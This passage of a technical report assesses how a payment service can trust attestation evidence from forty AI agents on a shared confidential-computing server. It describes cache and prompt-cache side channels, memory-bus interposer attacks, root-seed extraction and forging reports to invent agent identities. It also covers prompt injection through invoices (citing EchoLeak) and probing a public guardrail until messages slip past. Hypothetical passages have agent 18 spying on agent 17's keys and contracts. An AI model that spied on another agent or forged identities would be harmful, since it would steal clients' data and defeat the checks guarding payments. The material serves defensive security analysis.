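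Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, also list branch predictors, which predict the next instruction, and prefetchers, which predict the next piece of data. They write that AMD has made several specific attacks harder, but that side channels as a class remain outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

The host's operator can measure much more precisely than agent 18 because the hypervisor decides when each VM runs. *TDXploit* (2025), cited by Rezabek and colleagues, covers cache attacks and single-stepping (interrupting a VM after every instruction) on Intel's TDX. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews attacks on AMD processors that extract secrets from power readings and from performance counters, which count events inside the processor.

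AMD's memory encryption also leaks information because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An operator who watches the ciphertext can tell when a value returns without decrypting it. *CipherSteal* (2025), one of the attacks that Shen and Qin cite, used this to steal the inputs of neural networks running in protected hardware. This is probably the most relevant result for the firm, because an agent's input includes its client's invoices.

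AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext at all, and a way to keep a VM's performance counters private. According to Asad and colleagues, the newest version of AMD's report shows several such settings, and the payment service's verifier can insist on them:

| What the report shows | What to require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous multithreading, which runs two programs on one core at once | Off | Two VMs on one core share the most circuits |
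| Ciphertext hiding | Active, and required by the VM's policy | The operator can't compare ciphertexts |
| Moving memory pages | Forbidden by the VM's policy | Attackers have moved pages to learn about their contents |
| Active mitigations, at launch and now | The relevant fixes in both lists | New firmware alone doesn't show that a fix is active |

The first row matters for data corruption as well as leaks. In the StackWarp attack of 2026, which Shen and Qin also describe, poor coordination between the two halves of a core let an attacker corrupt data inside a VM. AMD has issued updates for it.

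None of these settings stops agent 18 from timing the cache. AMD offers ways to partition the cache, but the payment service can't confirm from the settings above that the host uses them. The firm should choose signing code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key, and replace the keys at every start so a leaked one soon becomes useless. If two clients are direct competitors, it could also put their agents on different servers.

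### Shared GPUs and a shared model

The forty agents probably share a GPU too. In a design like Omega's, the GPU's evidence covers the whole device, so a verifier can't use it to distinguish agent 17 from agent 18.

With seven partitions per GPU, the firm would need six GPUs to give every agent its own partition. A partition gives agent 17 separate evidence only if the GPU signs a report that identifies the partition and the VM using it. A report about the whole device would look the same for all seven tenants. Before relying on partitions, the verifier should compare reports from two partitions on the same GPU. If it can't tell them apart, the firm can give each client a whole GPU instead.

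A shared model server can leak text even when the hardware works perfectly. A language model must process the whole prompt before it answers, and many servers keep the intermediate results to reuse when another prompt begins with the same text. If processing takes 0.5 ms per word, a 4,000-word prompt takes 2 s, but only 0.1 s if the server already has results for the first 3,800 words. If agent 18 sends a guess at one of agent 17's supplier contracts and gets an unusually fast answer, it learns that somebody recently sent the same text.

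The simplest fix is a separate cache for each client. All agents from image A can still share the results for image A's standard instructions, because they already have those instructions. If the instructions make up 3,000 of the 4,000 words, a prompt with a new contract takes 0.5 s instead of 2 s, so most of the saving remains. The firm can show a client that the caches are separate by including this setting in the server's measurement.

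The operator can still see how long each answer takes. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leaks during text generation among the field's open problems.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

Leaks expose the information an agent holds, but an attacker who can forge hardware reports doesn't need an agent. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

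Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first, Battering RAM. Its interposer redirects memory accesses so that an attacker can reach protected data. AMD had already added a start-up check against an older version of this attack, but Battering RAM gets past it by redirecting accesses only after start-up. WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe memory traffic.

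The costs and findings in this table come from KU Leuven, the TEE.fail team's own summary (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026), and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs in a blockchain. The processor generations come from Intel's security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025).

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
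|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon (SGX); AMD SEV-SNP | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access | Server's motherboard | Server's memory slots | Server's memory slots |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Not given | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
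| Intel attestation keys | Open to attack | Extracted | Extracted |

Intel acknowledges that attackers can use both Battering RAM and WireTap against SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that Battering RAM let the researchers falsify attestation on AMD's processors.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness as the ciphertext attacks. Because equal data produces equal ciphertext, a listener can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values, then use it to recognise the values that pass by while the processor signs something. TEE.fail obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that had all its updates and that Intel's system rated fully trusted.

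The researchers used such a key to sign a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU work without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. A verifier normally relies on the confidential VM to identify the GPU it uses, so false evidence about the VM also undermines the GPU's evidence.

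On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, even though the program used code designed to resist timing attacks and the processor had ciphertext hiding. Their summary doesn't mention extracting AMD's attestation key. On the firm's AMD server, the operator could therefore use this attack to steal agent 17's key, but not to invent agents. A signing key in agent 17's vTPM would probably be vulnerable too, because the vTPM also runs in the VM's memory.

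Such equipment cost around $170,000 in earlier work. At the new price, almost any dishonest firm could afford the attack, though The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### A software attack on AMD's root seed

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that doesn't require opening the server. It targets AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware. The operator of the firm's server fully controls the host and can replace the firmware through the server's remote-management controller.

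The attack obtains the root seed, the secret from which the chip calculates its attestation keys. The chip starts from the root seed and hashes it repeatedly, and each firmware version gets a seed from a different point in the chain:

seed for version n − 1 = H(seed for version n)

Firmware version 4 can calculate the seed for version 3 by hashing once more, but it can't calculate the seed for version 5 because nobody can reverse the hash. The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware. The root seed is at the top of the chain, so anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

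This defeats the firmware recovery described earlier. However often the payment service raises its minimum firmware version, the operator can sign a report that shows the new minimum. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's customers now have a patch for the flaw that made the attack possible. But AMD fixed the seed in the chip at manufacture, and a patch can't change it, so a seed that somebody has already copied remains usable. Shen and Qin's proposed remedies include write-protecting the part of the chip that stores the seed, but this would require new hardware.

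The finding applies to Milan, and Shen and Qin don't claim that later generations have the same flaw. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so a verifier should be able to refuse Milan and still accept newer processors. Replacing a server is expensive, but it seems reasonable to require it of a firm that wants to move other people's money.

### Why one extracted key is enough for any number of agents

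An operator who has extracted one processor's attestation key can use an ordinary program on a laptop to create 1,000 key pairs and write a hardware report for each. For each report, the program copies image A's measurement, marks debugging as off, picks a random report ID and includes the hash of the new public key with the verifier's nonce. Each report's signature is valid because it is made with the real attestation key.

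The later checks don't help, because the program has the private half of each invented endorsement key and can complete the enrolment exchange and sign quotes with any PCR values. The issuer then gives all 1,000 "agents" certificates, although none of them has run in a confidential VM. A report takes a fraction of a second of computing time, so hardware no longer limits the number of identities.

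The operator can also impersonate the forty real agents by pretending that each has crashed and needs a new key.

AMD's certificate for the key names the chip, so all 1,000 invented agents in the forged reports appear to run on the same processor. That is about twice as many as SEV-SNP allows, so an issuer that counts active agents per chip would notice the excess. It wouldn't notice forty invented agents, and it can't count agents per chip if a provider-level key signs the reports.

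### Why the manufacturers exclude physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position and doesn't plan to assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM.

Intel's older SGX encrypted the same data differently each time and could detect altered or replayed data, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up these properties to protect up to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct this with an update to existing processors. Newer Xeons have a mode that detects changed memory, which gives some protection against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM, but it shouldn't be expected to stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

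The other reason is the design's assumption about who owns the server. Asad and colleagues explain that the design trusts the company housing the machine not to tamper with the hardware, but distrusts that company's hypervisor. This is odd but workable for a large cloud provider. The post from Ritual's employee says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An attack there would need several people to cooperate and stay quiet. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who argues that removing the host from the trust boundary was always a bad aim, and that confidential computing is really for making compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive.

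The forty-agent server is on the firm's premises, and the firm is the party the payment service distrusts. **The manufacturers' exclusion therefore applies to the most likely attacker.** Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that accept any machine with a valid hardware report, wherever it is. The manufacturers are right that they never promised protection against this attacker, but a service that trusts a hardware report even when the machine's owner may be the attacker depends on that protection.

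### What the payment service can do about false evidence

The best defence is to know who has physical control of the processor. A proof of location such as DCEA, or a list of approved processors, rules out a server in the firm's basement. Intel has published the Platform Ownership Endorsement format, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. After a suspected attack, a reset would give the processor a new identifier and invalidate the old statements. According to the Ritual employee's post, the tools for these endorsements weren't available yet. The endorsements would also help only if someone other than the firm signs them as operator.

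The payment service could therefore require the firm to rent a server from an independent provider before agents 1 to 40 may make large payments. If the firm insists on its own server, the payment service should treat the hardware evidence as protection against outsiders and careless staff, and set the agents' limits as if it had only the firm's word. An attack that costs $1,000 isn't worth much if a new agent can pay only €500 a day and all the firm's agents share that limit.

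A verifier also has to check what the measurement leaves out. When a VM starts, the host passes it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs. In an attack called BadAML (2025), a malicious host uses these tables to run its own code in the VM's kernel without changing the launch digest. The Ritual employee writes that Google's confidential VMs received the tables without measuring them. The firm's boot software should record them in a PCR, and the verifier should reject any it doesn't recognise.

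### A genuine agent that follows the wrong instructions

Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent will read, requires no flaw in the hardware. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

If a malicious invoice misleads agent 17, its payments still pass every attestation check. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". Collecting new evidence for each payment wouldn't help, because the malicious text is data in the agent's working memory and no program has changed.

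### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break its rules. Developers can claim to use one and then leave it out. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, present a way for users to check the claim without seeing the developer's private agent:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and a small wrapper program into a TEE, which measures both.
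2. The wrapper then loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't include the agent, so its prompts stay secret.
3. The agent's inputs, tool calls and answers all pass through the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs a report with the measurement and a hash of the input and the answer.
5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the report. The user also checks the hash.

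Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. These are fairly easy tests, since checking a hash or signature should reveal any change to the file.

They measured the delay with one guardrail for harmful content and one that checks facts on the web. These totals add up the guardrail, the agent's answer and, with the proof, about 0.1 s for the signed report:

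| Guardrail | Ordinary server | With proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2.47 s | 3.47 s | 41% |
| Fact checking | 17.9 s | 22.9 s | 28% |

Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%. Individual answers varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave needs more memory. A firm that already pays for confidential VMs would probably face a smaller increase.

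A valid proof doesn't mean the answer is safe, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it that way. The content guardrail recognised only 54% of unsafe messages in their test, so the other 46% would pass with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test messages against it in private until one gets through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts, not executable code.

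The prototype also relied on outside services to run its language models, including the one that detects harmful content. The proof shows that the wrapper called these services, but the user has to trust them to run the right models. In the chatbot version, the hash covers the answer but not the question. If agent 17 worked this way, someone could present its answer "yes, pay it" about invoice 86 as an answer about invoice 87.

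Nitro also requires trust in Amazon, which measures the code and signs the report. Relying on Amazon has an advantage for the payment service, though, because the firm can't put an interposer in Amazon's servers.

A simpler guardrail would work better for agent 17 than either of those tested. The finance manager could sign each approved invoice on a separate device, and a short program could block any payment without a matching signature. A malicious invoice might still mislead the language model, but the model couldn't produce the manager's signature. The payment service would require proof that this program had checked the exact payment. At 0.1 s per report, 200 payments a day would add about 20 s. The remaining risk is that the manager approves a false invoice.

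### How far each failure reaches among the forty agents

Below, the number of compromised identities means the number of names an attacker can use or control. A failure that doesn't show in the attestation evidence may still show in the payment records.

| Failure | Identities compromised | Would it show in the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 18 learns part of a contract from the model server's cache | None, but one client's data leaks | No, though the server's measurement can show whether clients share a cache |
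| Agent 18 learns agent 17's key through the processor's cache | 1 | No |
| The operator reads keys from the memory bus | Up to 40 | No |
| The host runs its own code through unmeasured start-up tables | Up to 40 | Only if the boot software measures the tables |
| Somebody extracts the processor's attestation key | All 40, and any number of invented agents | Not in a single report; too many agents on one chip would be a warning |
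| Somebody extracts a Milan processor's root seed | All 40, and any number of invented agents, even after firmware updates | No, but the certificates show that the processor is a Milan |
| A malicious invoice misleads agent 17 | 1, or up to 40 if every agent reads the same text | No |
| The guardrail misses a bad payment | 1 for each agent misled | No, the proof is valid |
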